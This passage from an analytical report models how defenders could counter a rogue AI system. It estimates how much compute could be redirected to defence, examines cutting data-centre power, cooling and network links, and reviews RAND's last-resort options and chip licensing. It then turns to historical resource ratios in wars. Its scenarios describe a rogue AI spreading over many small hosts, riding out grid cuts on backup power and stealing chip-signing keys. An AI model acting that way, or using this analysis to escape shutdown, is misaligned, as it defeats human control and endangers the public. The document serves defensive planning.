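Several things made this transfer unusually easy. The site already had power, cooling and working chips of a kind that Anthropic used elsewhere. SpaceX was training its own next model at Colossus 2, so it could spare the older site. It also had a strong incentive, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a price that Epoch AI suspects included a large premium. Defenders who wanted chips that were serving thousands of separate customers would probably have to wait longer or pay more.

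Anthropic was short of chips and raised its customers' usage limits on the day of the announcement. Unless it kept some capacity in reserve, the site would soon have been as busy as its other sites.

### Free access for defenders

Developers have also started giving defenders access to their models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to these partners and more than 40 other organisations. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme with three levels of access.

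OpenAI began with a smaller offer of $10 million in credits, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI widened the scheme in April 2026 to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The scheme checks individuals' identities automatically, which should be faster than reviewing each organisation's security. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services.

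These sums would rent only a small share of the fleet. At $2.50 per hour, $100 million would rent about 4,600 H100s for a year, or 0.03% of the fleet's 16 million. If OpenAI spent its whole $1 billion on renting chips in one year, it would add another 46,000, for a total of about 0.3%. Both figures are upper limits, because part of OpenAI's money goes to training and support, and the price of using a model covers more than chip rental.

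Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, so $100 million would buy at most 800 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced that many in about an hour in October 2025, though Mythos may need more computing power per token. The same money would now buy more, since Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $40 per million output tokens.

Even so, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. By June, Anthropic thought checking, reporting and fixing the flaws had become the bottleneck.

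### Values of m for a day, a month and a year

No government or company has published an estimate of m, so the values below are judgements based on these cases. All of them, including the one-year estimates, are shares of the original 16 million H100e. The last two columns apply the break-even condition to a rogue system with 10,000 H100e, assuming trustworthy defenders and equally good models on both sides.

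| Time and estimate | m | H100e | What would have to happen | Largest handicap offset, β = 0.5 | Largest handicap offset, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day, low | 0.03% | 4,800 | Defenders have only a scheme the size of Glasswing | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| One day, middle | 0.5% | 80,000 | A developer as large as OpenAI pauses research on a twentieth of its chips | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| One day, high | 5% | 800,000 | The five leading developers each redirect about an eighth of their chips | 8.9 | 3.0 |
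| One month, low | 0.3% | 48,000 | Defenders have schemes the size of Glasswing and Daybreak | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One month, middle | 2% | 320,000 | A site the size of Colossus 1 changes users | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| One month, high | 10% | 1.6 million | The five developers each redirect about a quarter of their chips | 13 | 3.6 |
| One year, low | 2% | 320,000 | One large site stays on defence after public concern fades | 5.7 | 2.4 |
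| One year, middle | 10% | 1.6 million | Companies assign one in sixteen newly installed chips to defence | 13 | 3.6 |
| One year, high | 50% | 8 million | Governments ration computing power as they would in a major war | 28 | 5.3 |

The middle estimate for a year may be easier to reach than it looks. If the fleet keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, companies will install about 26 million H100e in that time. Defenders could get 1.6 million of them without taking chips from existing customers, though they would have to outbid developers who want the new chips.

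The one-day estimates matter most if the rogue system acts quickly, but they are also the least certain. They assume that developers notice the problem, agree that it is serious and already have defensive work for the chips to do. The organisers of the 2020 consortium took two weeks to start their first project, although everyone knew about the pandemic. A developer that redirected its own chips wouldn't have to negotiate with anyone, but its managers would still have to decide to stop valuable research for what might be a false alarm.

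Defenders might not be able to redirect enough computing power within a day to counter a rogue system with 300,000 H100e. With β = 0.5, they would need more than 7.5% of the fleet to overcome a twofold handicap, which is above even the high estimate of the share that could be redirected in a day.

Redirecting chips quickly could also lower the trusted share t. Developers who redirected 800,000 H100e in a day would have little time to check whether the models running on them were trustworthy, and the rogue system might be a copy of one of those models. They could prepare by testing a few models in advance and agreeing which chips would run them. If this let defenders redirect 2% of the fleet on the first day instead of 0.5%, their advantage that day would rise from 2.8 to 5.7.

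## Cutting off power, cooling and network access

Defenders can take chips away from the rogue system instead of redirecting more chips to defence. In the running example, the rogue system has 10,000 H100e, and defenders who redirect 1% of the legitimate fleet have an advantage of 4. If they cut the rogue system down to 1,000 H100e, their advantage rises to about 13, the same as if they had redirected 10% of the fleet. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and network links, and losing any of these can stop or isolate it.

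The same cut may disable legitimate chips too. If it removes a share x of the defenders' compute and a share y of the rogue system's, the compute ratio becomes

**R × (1 − x) / (1 − y)**

The cut improves the ratio only if it removes a larger share of the rogue system's chips than of the legitimate fleet. For example, shutting down a data centre with 7.5% of the legitimate fleet improves the ratio only if the site also holds more than 7.5% of the rogue system's chips. This comparison leaves out the harm to the site's other customers.

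### Electricity

Electricity reaches a large data centre through high-voltage lines and a substation, then passes through uninterruptible power supplies, which take over the moment the grid falters. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that most of these use batteries, which last only long enough to start a backup generator. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.)

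The data centre's operator can stop the chips within seconds by opening the breakers between the backup system and the servers. A utility can cut only the grid supply, and the site then runs on its generators until they are out of fuel.

OpenAI's fleet draws 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100e draws 11 megawatts. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running the site on them would take about 66,000 litres a day, or two tanker trucks. To stop the chips from outside, the authorities would have to cut the power line, block fuel deliveries and wait for the tanks to empty.

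An accident in Virginia shows how quickly backup power takes over. On 10 July 2024, lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second. Many data centres there had controls that counted such dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at once. The total reached about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres, and most of it stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect these data centres by hand.

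NERC found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected them and switched them to backup power. A utility that cut the line to a rogue system's data centre would trigger the same switch to backup power, and the system could keep running.

The accident also shows why operators shouldn't disconnect very large sites abruptly. When demand disappears, the grid suddenly has too much power, so its frequency and voltage rise. According to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*, this has been compared to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning. In 2024 the frequency returned to normal in about four minutes. On 22 July 2026, another line failure in Virginia led data centres to stop drawing about 3,800 megawatts from the grid, according to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states. The first data centres to disconnect raised the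 voltage, which caused others to disconnect too. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes.

Switching off 11 megawatts wouldn't disrupt a grid that can survive the sudden loss of the data centres that disconnected in 2024. But a site as large as Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, would draw about 1.3 gigawatts at the same power per H100 equivalent, nearly as much as those data centres drew. Its operator should warn the grid's controllers before shutting it down, or shut it down in stages.

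Now suppose the rogue system spreads its 10,000 H100e over 1,000 sites, ten at each. Each site draws 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home electric-car charger. The local utility could cut off any one site, but no single operator supplies them all, and their electricity use doesn't stand out. If investigators could trace each site only to a local line that also served 1,000 homes, they would have to black out a million homes to stop the whole system.

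### Cooling

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If cooling stopped completely in a hall with 10,000 cubic metres of air, 11 megawatts of heat would warm that air by almost one degree Celsius per second. Walls, equipment and water in the pipes would absorb some of the heat, but the chips would probably slow down or shut down within minutes. Backup power makes little difference, because it keeps the chips producing heat.

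Cooling often fails only partly, though, and then it takes much longer to stop the computers. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. In a statement reported in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CyrusOne admitted that its staff and contractors had overloaded the cooling system by failing to drain the cooling towers properly before freezing weather. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. local time on 27 November. CME told its own clients that trading had stopped at 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later.

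*Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outage at a data centre used by CME stopped trading in oil, gold and interest-rate futures from Tokyo to New York. Temperatures inside passed 38°C, and the outage lasted about ten hours. CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it because it expected the problem to be brief. Defenders who shut down a shared data centre could cause similar disruption, especially if its other customers expected service to return soon.

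The building's operator controls the cooling, but outsiders can disrupt it by hacking the control system or, at sites that cool by evaporation, by cutting off the water. This mainly makes sense when the operator refuses to help, because a cooperative operator can switch off the chips, which is faster and less likely to damage them.

### Network links

Data centres connect to the outside world through fibre-optic cables, usually from several telecommunications companies. The data centre's operator can cut all these connections in seconds by switching off a few routers or unplugging the cables. A telecommunications company can cut only its own links, and the site may have others, including satellite connections.

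The chips keep running after the network is cut, so a rogue system could go on planning or training on data it already had, but it couldn't attack anyone outside, copy itself elsewhere or pay for the computers it rents. Cutting the network also preserves evidence, since investigators can study a system that is still running. They would need to prevent staff from carrying drives out of the building or bringing in a mobile connection.

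| Lever | Who can use it | When the chips stop | What delays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakers in the building | The operator | Within seconds | Staff have to reach them |
| Grid supply | The utility | When the generators run out of fuel | Stored fuel and new deliveries |
| Cooling | The operator, sometimes the water supplier | Within minutes if all cooling stops | Spare equipment, cold weather |
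| Network | The operator and telecommunications carriers | They keep running, but in isolation | Spare cables, satellite links |

### RAND's study of last resorts

Cutting off power, cooling or network access does not work well against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), examined three things the United States could do alone and at short notice if such a system threatened humanity or the survival of the government.

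The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to ruin many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody could be sure of the effect without trying it. The pulse might do more harm to the public power grid than to the rogue system's chips, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. If defenders know which data centres to target, Vermeer thinks it would be better to cut the power to those centres.

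Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but many of those companies are abroad. It could more easily shut down the root servers of DNS, the internet's address directory, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them have headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would then fail after about a day, when stored copies expired, but a rogue AI could keep its own list of addresses. Governments could also disconnect the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points, where networks meet, and important groups of undersea cables. That would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but large companies have private cables, and satellites would still work.

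An internet shutdown would badly disrupt finance, public safety and much else. It would contain the rogue system but not remove it, and people would then have to coordinate the removal without the internet.

The last option is to release AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Defenders could use them without finding the buildings where the rogue system runs, but the programs would also take computing power from the machines' owners. A "hunter/killer AI" would instead look for and delete copies of the rogue system. Its operators would have to keep it under control, and the restrictions might make it too weak to win. But it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue system would have to use whatever chips it could find. Vermeer thinks this advantage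 might be enough to overcome the restrictions, if capability in practice depends on computing power.

Under the break-even condition, a hunter with sixteen times the rogue system's compute could offset a fourfold handicap if β = 0.5, but only a twofold one if β = 0.25.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. AI tools look the most promising of the three options, but they are highly speculative. Vermeer therefore recommends preventing such a crisis and planning responses with other countries beforehand.

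RAND also tested how officials might react to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former officials and researchers advised an imaginary president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Even before learning this, they considered isolating suspect data centres a "no-regret" step, worth taking whoever was behind the attack. But they judged the government poorly equipped to shut down machines such as robots, vehicles and water systems, and they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first. They also wanted a private channel to the Chinese government to coordinate a response.

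### Controls on chips

If chips needed regular permission to run, defenders could stop a scattered system without visiting every site. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers of advanced AI chips to hold licences that record each chip, its buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against these records, with help from tamper-evident cameras. New firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could also use signal delays to estimate the chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

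Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital signature. If nine tenths of the rogue system's chips had this feature and their signatures expired, the rogue system's computing power would fall from 10,000 H100e to 1,000, however many buildings it used. Defenders would still have to know which chips to refuse, because a rogue system that rented chips under a false name would keep getting signatures until somebody noticed.

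Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect firmware to stop all smuggling. Older chips would lack the feature, and a skilled attacker might remove it. The feature could also hurt the defenders, who own most of the chips. If a rogue system stole the signing keys or blocked the signing service, it could switch off far more legitimate chips than its own. Several independent signing services and a longer interval between signatures would reduce that danger, but the longer interval would also give stolen chips more time to run.

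### Sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss sabotage, but as a way for states to deter each other from building a dangerously powerful AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. A state that feared a rival's project could first spy on it, then use hackers or coerced insiders to sabotage the training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and finally bomb the site. Data centres above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

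The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restore a saved copy of a sabotaged model, and that chips of different types spread across many sites are hard to destroy together. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also argues that governments can't reliably tell when a rival has gone too far, because AI research advances in small steps. It would prefer that governments watch for something easier to see, such as chip factories or large concentrations of chips.

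Deterrence may not work on a rogue AI, but defenders could use the same methods to weaken one. Destroying 11% of its chips would raise their advantage only from 4 to about 4.2. Sabotage that stopped the rogue AI for a month would help more. By the middle estimates, defenders could redirect about four times as many chips in that month as they could in a day, which would double their advantage.

### A rogue system in an unwilling country

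Suppose the 10,000 H100e are in one building in a country whose government won't act, perhaps because it thinks the alarm is a trick or wants to use the rogue system itself. The building's operator could stop the chips in seconds, but defenders abroad can't order it to.

Defenders could cut the internet connections of the country where the rogue system is running. Even if that country had as many chips as China, defenders would lose little of their advantage in computing power, so losing access to those chips would be worthwhile if it really isolated the system. But satellites and private cables might keep the system connected, and every hospital, bank and business in the country would suffer. The government might also respond by protecting the building that houses the system.

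Bombing the site would probably stop the chips there. It could also start a war, which the formula leaves out, and it would fail if the rogue system had already copied itself elsewhere. Cutting off the chips by force therefore probably hurts defenders more than the rogue system, except in the gravest emergencies. Persuading the government would do them much less harm. In RAND's exercises, the players wanted rapid cooperation with China if a rogue AI was responsible but prepared for conflict if they blamed China itself. They couldn't easily do both, so a mistake about who was responsible might prevent them from using the best way to stop the chips.

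### A rogue system on many small hosts

If a rogue system runs on 1,000 sites with ten H100e each, defenders have to find the sites as well as cut them off. Suppose investigators find and close a tenth of the remaining sites each week, while the rogue system sets up 20 new ones. The total would settle at 200 sites, or 2,000 H100e, and the defenders' advantage would rise from 4 to about 9. If the rogue system set up 100 new sites a week instead, the closures would only hold the total at 1,000.

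Closing one site at a time does little harm to other people, but broad measures do much more and may hurt defenders most. Suppose an internet shutdown made 90% of the chips used for defence useless, because they could no longer receive logs or send out patches, while the rogue system lost only half of its computing power. The defenders would have 16,000 usable H100e against the rogue system's 5,000, and their advantage would fall from 4 to about 1.8. Both losses are guesses, but defenders who protect the whole world probably need the network more than the rogue system does, because its scattered copies can work alone.

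A brief shutdown could still help if the rogue system was about to spread to many new machines. For longer efforts, defenders would do better to refuse signatures to suspect chips, close hacked accounts and trace rent payments.

### A rogue system inside a hyperscaler

A rogue system on a large American cloud company's own chips is the easiest to cut off. The company controls the breakers, the generators and the network, and doesn't need to enter anyone else's property. If the rogue system has tampered with the software that runs the building, staff can still use manual switches, as long as they don't depend on the same software.

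The owner may not know which chips to stop, though. Suppose half of the rogue system's 10,000 H100e are somewhere in a data centre as large as Colossus 2. If the owner shuts down the whole site, legitimate actors lose 1.2 million H100e, but the rogue system loses half of its computing power. The defenders' advantage rises from 4 to about 5.4, so the shutdown is worth it if only computing power counts, even though legitimate actors were using more than 99% of the chips it stops.

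A shutdown would cost the owner about $3 million an hour, at $2.50 per chip per hour, and customers might lose much more. Managers could therefore hesitate, as CME did when it expected a short outage. Owners could limit the loss by dividing a site into sections with separate power and network switches. If a site had 100 equal sections and the owner knew which one held the rogue system, a shutdown would stop 12,000 H100e instead of 1.2 million and cost about $30,000 an hour.

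If the owner knew only that the rogue system was somewhere in the company, shutting down everything could do more harm than good. A company the size of Google has about a quarter of the world's chips, so a full shutdown would improve the ratio of the defenders' compute to the rogue system's only if more than a quarter of the rogue system's chips were there. Even then, the loss of cloud services could harm more people than the rogue system had so far. The owner would do better to cut the outside connections of the most suspicious sections first and search them while other customers' work continued.

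## How well measures of national resources predict who wins wars

Wars are the best-recorded contests between sides with unequal resources. Political scientists have listed the wars and smaller military disputes of the past two centuries and compiled yearly figures for each country's population, industry and armed forces. They can use these records to check how often the side with more resources won. The answer depends on how they measure resources and which conflicts they include.

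### The standard index

The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the political scientists David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972. Williams, in *The Balance of Power and War*, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. For each component, researchers divide a country's figure by the world total. The country's score is the average of the six shares, so it lies between 0 and 1.

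Take two imaginary countries with these shares of the world total:

| Component | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 4% | 10% |
| Military personnel | 12% | 4% |
| Iron and steel | 5% | 6% |
| Energy | 6% | 9% |
| Total population | 18% | 3% |
| Urban population | 15% | 4% |
| **Average (CINC score)** | **10%** | **6%** |

Researchers often compare two opponents using the capability ratio, which is one side's score divided by the sum of both scores. If Country A scores 0.10 and Country B scores 0.06, A's ratio is 0.10 / 0.16, or 0.625, so A is the favourite.

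A's lead comes entirely from its large population. Three of the index's six components count people directly, and none measures technology or how much each person produces. For 2007, the index gives China about 20% of the world's capabilities and the United States about 14%, although the American economy was then roughly four times as large as China's at market exchange rates. The quality of the data also varies. Researchers can trace 95% of the energy figures to a source, but only 44% of the iron and steel figures.

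### Gross and net resources

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that measures of a country's total resources are misleading because a country has to spend much of what it produces on itself. A poor country with a billion people must feed, police and protect them all before it can pay for a war abroad. Beckley therefore proposes subtracting each country's liabilities from its assets and comparing what is left. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain easily defeated China, even though China's total output was several times Britain's.

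Nobody has full accounts of this kind for the past two centuries, so Beckley approximates them with GDP multiplied by GDP per person. If two countries have the same GDP, the one with half as many people scores twice as high. In 2020, Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed a more direct measure, surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus the cost of keeping everyone alive.

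Suppose Country A has 1.2 billion people and an output of $6 trillion, while Country B has 200 million people and an output of $8 trillion. If bare survival costs $1,000 per person per year, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Country A | Country B | Stronger country |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 10% | 6% | A, by 1.7 to 1 |
| GDP | $6 trillion | $8 trillion | B, by 1.3 to 1 |
| Surplus domestic product | $4.8 trillion | $7.8 trillion | B, by 1.6 to 1 |
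| GDP × GDP per person (A = 1) | 1 | 10.7 | B, by 10.7 to 1 |

Beckley's stand-in favours B far more than plain subtraction does, so it is only loosely a measure of net resources. It gives weight mainly to productivity. Beckley has a separate reason for wanting that, having argued in a 2010 article that economic development makes armed forces more effective. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), democracy and Western culture didn't explain differences in military power once Beckley held GDP per person constant.

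In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley finds that GDP multiplied by GDP per capita predicts the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures of resources do. It works less well for small countries. By this formula, Luxembourg is about 50 times as powerful as Ethiopia, even though Ethiopia has more than a hundred times as many soldiers.

The choice of measure also affects judgements about the current balance of power. Beckley concludes that the American lead over China is much larger than most people assume. Lind (2024), however, compares today's countries with the great powers of the past two centuries and concludes that China has become a superpower.

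### Forecasting the outcome of disputes

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, gave CINC a harder test. They looked at militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These can end in a win for either side or a stalemate. They fitted statistical models to some of the disputes and scored the models' forecasts on others. Using separate disputes for the test matters because a sufficiently flexible model can match almost any past record without being able to predict anything new.

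Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of disputes. For comparison, a forecaster who knows only how often each outcome occurs does fairly well by always calling a stalemate likely, because most disputes end in one.

They then built a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same underlying data. They trained several machine-learning models to find the combinations of components that best predicted outcomes, rather than giving every component equal weight, and merged the models' forecasts. The new score removes about ten times as much forecasting error as the capability ratio, but still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the ratio removed 2% of the error, for example, the DOE score would remove about 20%.

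Much of CINC's weakness therefore comes from averaging the raw figures, which hides information about who is likely to win. Using DOE scores instead can also change what researchers conclude. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study with DOE scores, they found, contrary to the original result, that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has far more power. In 18 other analyses, replacing CINC with DOE scores usually improved the fit. But a DOE score forecasts outcomes without explaining them, so a government couldn't use it to decide whether to buy more ships or build more steel mills.

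Alliances make power even harder to measure. Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay argue in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* that a coalition's power isn't the sum of its members' power, since partners compete and leave work to each other. They estimate that the effectiveness of a country's forces depends most on its demographic and economic characteristics, and less on its type of government. This broadly matches Beckley's view.

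### Wars that the weaker side won

Wars between very unequal sides should be easier to predict than ordinary disputes. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power, which he measured by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Obstacles to enduring peace in asymmetric conflicts* (2007) breaks down the results by period:

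| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 30 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 62 | 79% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 28 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 21 | 49% |
| Total | 198 | 141 | 71% |

Sides with a tenfold advantage in strength, measured as population multiplied by troops, won 71% of the time, or odds of only about 2.5 to 1. After 1950, they won no more than about half the time. However, this measure exaggerates the gap, because a side with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers counts as ten times as strong. It also leaves out money and industry.

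Arreguín-Toft thinks the best predictor of who wins an unequal war is how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one its will to fight. A strong attacker can use conventional attack, which is direct, or "barbarism" (violence against civilians), which is indirect. A weak defender can use conventional defence or guerrilla warfare, in which small groups avoid open battle and wear the enemy down.

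If both sides use the same kind of strategy, the stronger side's resources should let it win quickly. If they use opposite kinds, the stronger army may spend years chasing an enemy that refuses to fight, until the public at home loses patience. Arreguín-Toft compares this to the 1974 boxing match in which Muhammad Ali leaned on the ropes, let George Foreman tire himself out punching, and then knocked him out.

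Figures from Arreguín-Toft's later book, reproduced in a reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013), give this theory some support. The stronger side won 77% of the 151 wars in which the two sides' strategies matched, but only 36% of the 22 in which they didn't.

Those percentages mean that the weaker side won about 35 wars with matching strategies and 14 with opposite ones. More than two thirds of its victories came in wars that, on this theory, it should have lost. The result for opposite strategies is also fragile, because if the weaker side had lost three of those 14 wars, the two sides would have won equally often. Opposite strategies seem to help the weaker side a lot, but they explain only a minority of its victories.

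In 2009, Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson offered another explanation for why strong states have done worse over time. They studied 286 insurgencies since 1800 and found that states with more mechanised armies were less likely to win. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and get their supplies from depots have less contact with villagers, so they find it harder to learn who the insurgents are. If Lyall and Wilson are right, more equipment can be a disadvantage when fighting insurgents.

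### Unequal stakes and military skill

Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because they have less at stake. The weaker side is fighting for survival or independence. The stronger side faces no threat of invasion and has other concerns, so its leaders can't easily justify conscription, higher taxes or heavy losses. The weaker side doesn't have to win any battles, as long as it can keep fighting until its opponent's public wants to stop.

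A weaker side can outlast a stronger one even when it suffers far more. Suppose each side gives up once its losses reach some limit. If the stronger side inflicts losses 20 times as fast as it suffers them, but the weaker side is willing to bear 100 times the losses that the stronger side is, the stronger side gives up first.

Arreguín-Toft objects to Mack's theory that greater power makes countries care less about winning. If it did, he argues, the strongest countries would lose most often, but they usually win. Leaders also tend to treat distant wars as vital once they are fighting in them, because they fear that a defeat would encourage other enemies. The theory is therefore better at explaining why some long wars ended as they did than at predicting which wars the stronger side will lose.

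In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle studies battles between regular armies and concludes that how a side uses its forces matters more than how many it has. Biddle's "modern system" is a set of methods that armies developed by 1918 to survive modern firepower. Soldiers spread out, use cover and advance in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve. These methods are hard to learn, and many armies never master them.

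In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, for example, British armoured divisions attacked German positions near Caen, in Normandy. The British had far more tanks and enormous air support, but the Germans had prepared deep defences. The British advanced only about ten kilometres and lost hundreds of tanks. Biddle also found that simple counts of resources predict the winners of wars only slightly better than a coin toss, much as Carroll and Kenkel later found for disputes. Skill depends partly on wealth, though, because good training costs money, and Beckley would expect richer countries to have more skilful armies.

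### Which wars enter the record

All these win rates come from wars that somebody chose to fight. As the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue paper points out, if power guaranteed victory, the weaker side would give in without a war. Suppose 100 pairs of very unequal countries quarrel, the weaker one gives in 80 times, and the other 20 quarrels lead to war. If the stronger country wins 14 of those wars, its win rate in war is 70%, but it has got its way in 94 of the 100 quarrels. A list of wars therefore understates how much a large lead in resources helps. Strong countries can also avoid wars they expect to lose, however, which may bias the win rates the other way.

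Williams ran two tests on data from 1816 to 2014, and the results depended on the comparison used. In the first, a country was more likely to start a confrontation if it was stronger than its opponent. In the second, confrontations were less likely between countries with very unequal power. Williams treats the results as contradictory, but both could be true if stronger countries start more of the confrontations and very weak ones usually back down. In both tests, the balance of power had almost no practical effect on the chance of a confrontation.

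Lists of wars also leave out small conflicts, usually those with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, so a revolt that an empire crushed in a few days may not count. This removes some of the stronger side's easiest victories. The lists can make weak countries look more isolated than they were, because many of those that won had help from a powerful ally.

Whether a war is recorded as a win for the stronger side can depend on the end date researchers choose. Arreguín-Toft (2005) contrasts the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan after a decade of fighting with an American victory there within a few months in 2002. But the war continued, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as American forces left. Researchers who used 2021 as the end date would count it as a loss for the stronger side.

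Researchers classify each side's strategy after they know who won, and they might be more willing to call a strategy badly chosen if it failed. Weak countries are also more likely to use guerrilla warfare where mountains, forests or a friendly population would help them anyway, so some of its apparent success may come from those advantages.

### The United States against Japan and in Vietnam

The United States fought much poorer opponents in both the Pacific War and the Vietnam War, but won only the first.

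When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's. For the first six months this made little difference, and Japan conquered the Philippines, Malaya, Burma and the Dutch East Indies. Isoroku Yamamoto, the admiral who planned the attack, had warned Japan's prime minister in 1940 that he could promise success for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would happen after that.

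The warning proved accurate. Japan lost four aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway in June 1942 and struggled to replace them, while the United States brought 17 large new carriers into service before the war ended. In 1944, the United States, which was also fighting Germany, built about 96,000 military aircraft, more than three times Japan's total of about 28,000. Japan had narrowed the gap by putting a larger share of its economy into the war, which is consistent with Hirshleifer's argument about poorer contenders.

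In Vietnam, the gap in wealth was far greater. The United States had more than half a million troops there at the peak in 1969, and it dropped about 7 million tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, over three times what it dropped in the Second World War. It withdrew its forces in 1973, and North Vietnam captured Saigon two years later. About 58,000 Americans died. Vietnam's government later put the dead on the communist side at 1.1 million, roughly a hundred times as many relative to population.

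North Vietnam was fighting to unify the country, while the United States was defending an ally on the other side of the Pacific. The Vietnam War cost the United States only a little over 2% of national output in 1968, its most expensive year, whereas American military spending reached about 40% during the Second World War. American presidents also feared that China would intervene, as it had in Korea, so they never invaded the North and for years restricted bombing around its main cities.

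Each additional year of the war against Japan gave the United States more ships and aircraft to destroy a navy that Japan could not replace. In Vietnam, each additional year brought more American casualties and more opposition at home, while the enemy could retreat across the border to recover. North Vietnam also received weapons from the Soviet Union and China, so American bombing could not destroy the factories that supplied it. Because the two wars differed in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

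### What resource ratios can predict

A small lead in resources is a weak predictor of who will win a war. A very large lead makes victory more likely, but even sides with a tenfold lead have faced a substantial risk of defeat. Resources matter most in long wars in which both sides commit much of what they have and try to destroy each other's forces. They matter less if the richer side cares little about the outcome, can't find its enemy, or doesn't have time to increase production before the war ends. Predicting the outcome therefore requires estimating how much each side will spend and how well it will fight, as well as how much it owns.

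This record is only a rough guide to a conflict with a rogue AI. If the odds of victory rose as a power of the resource ratio, the 71% win rate would imply an exponent of at most about 0.4, somewhat below the 0.5 used for β in the running example. But wars offer no close parallel to stealing a copy of an opponent's best AI model. A country that captured an enemy's tank design still needed steel, factories and trained crews to make use of it, whereas a rogue AI with stolen weights would need only chips. Defenders could therefore lose their lead in quality much faster than countries usually do in war.
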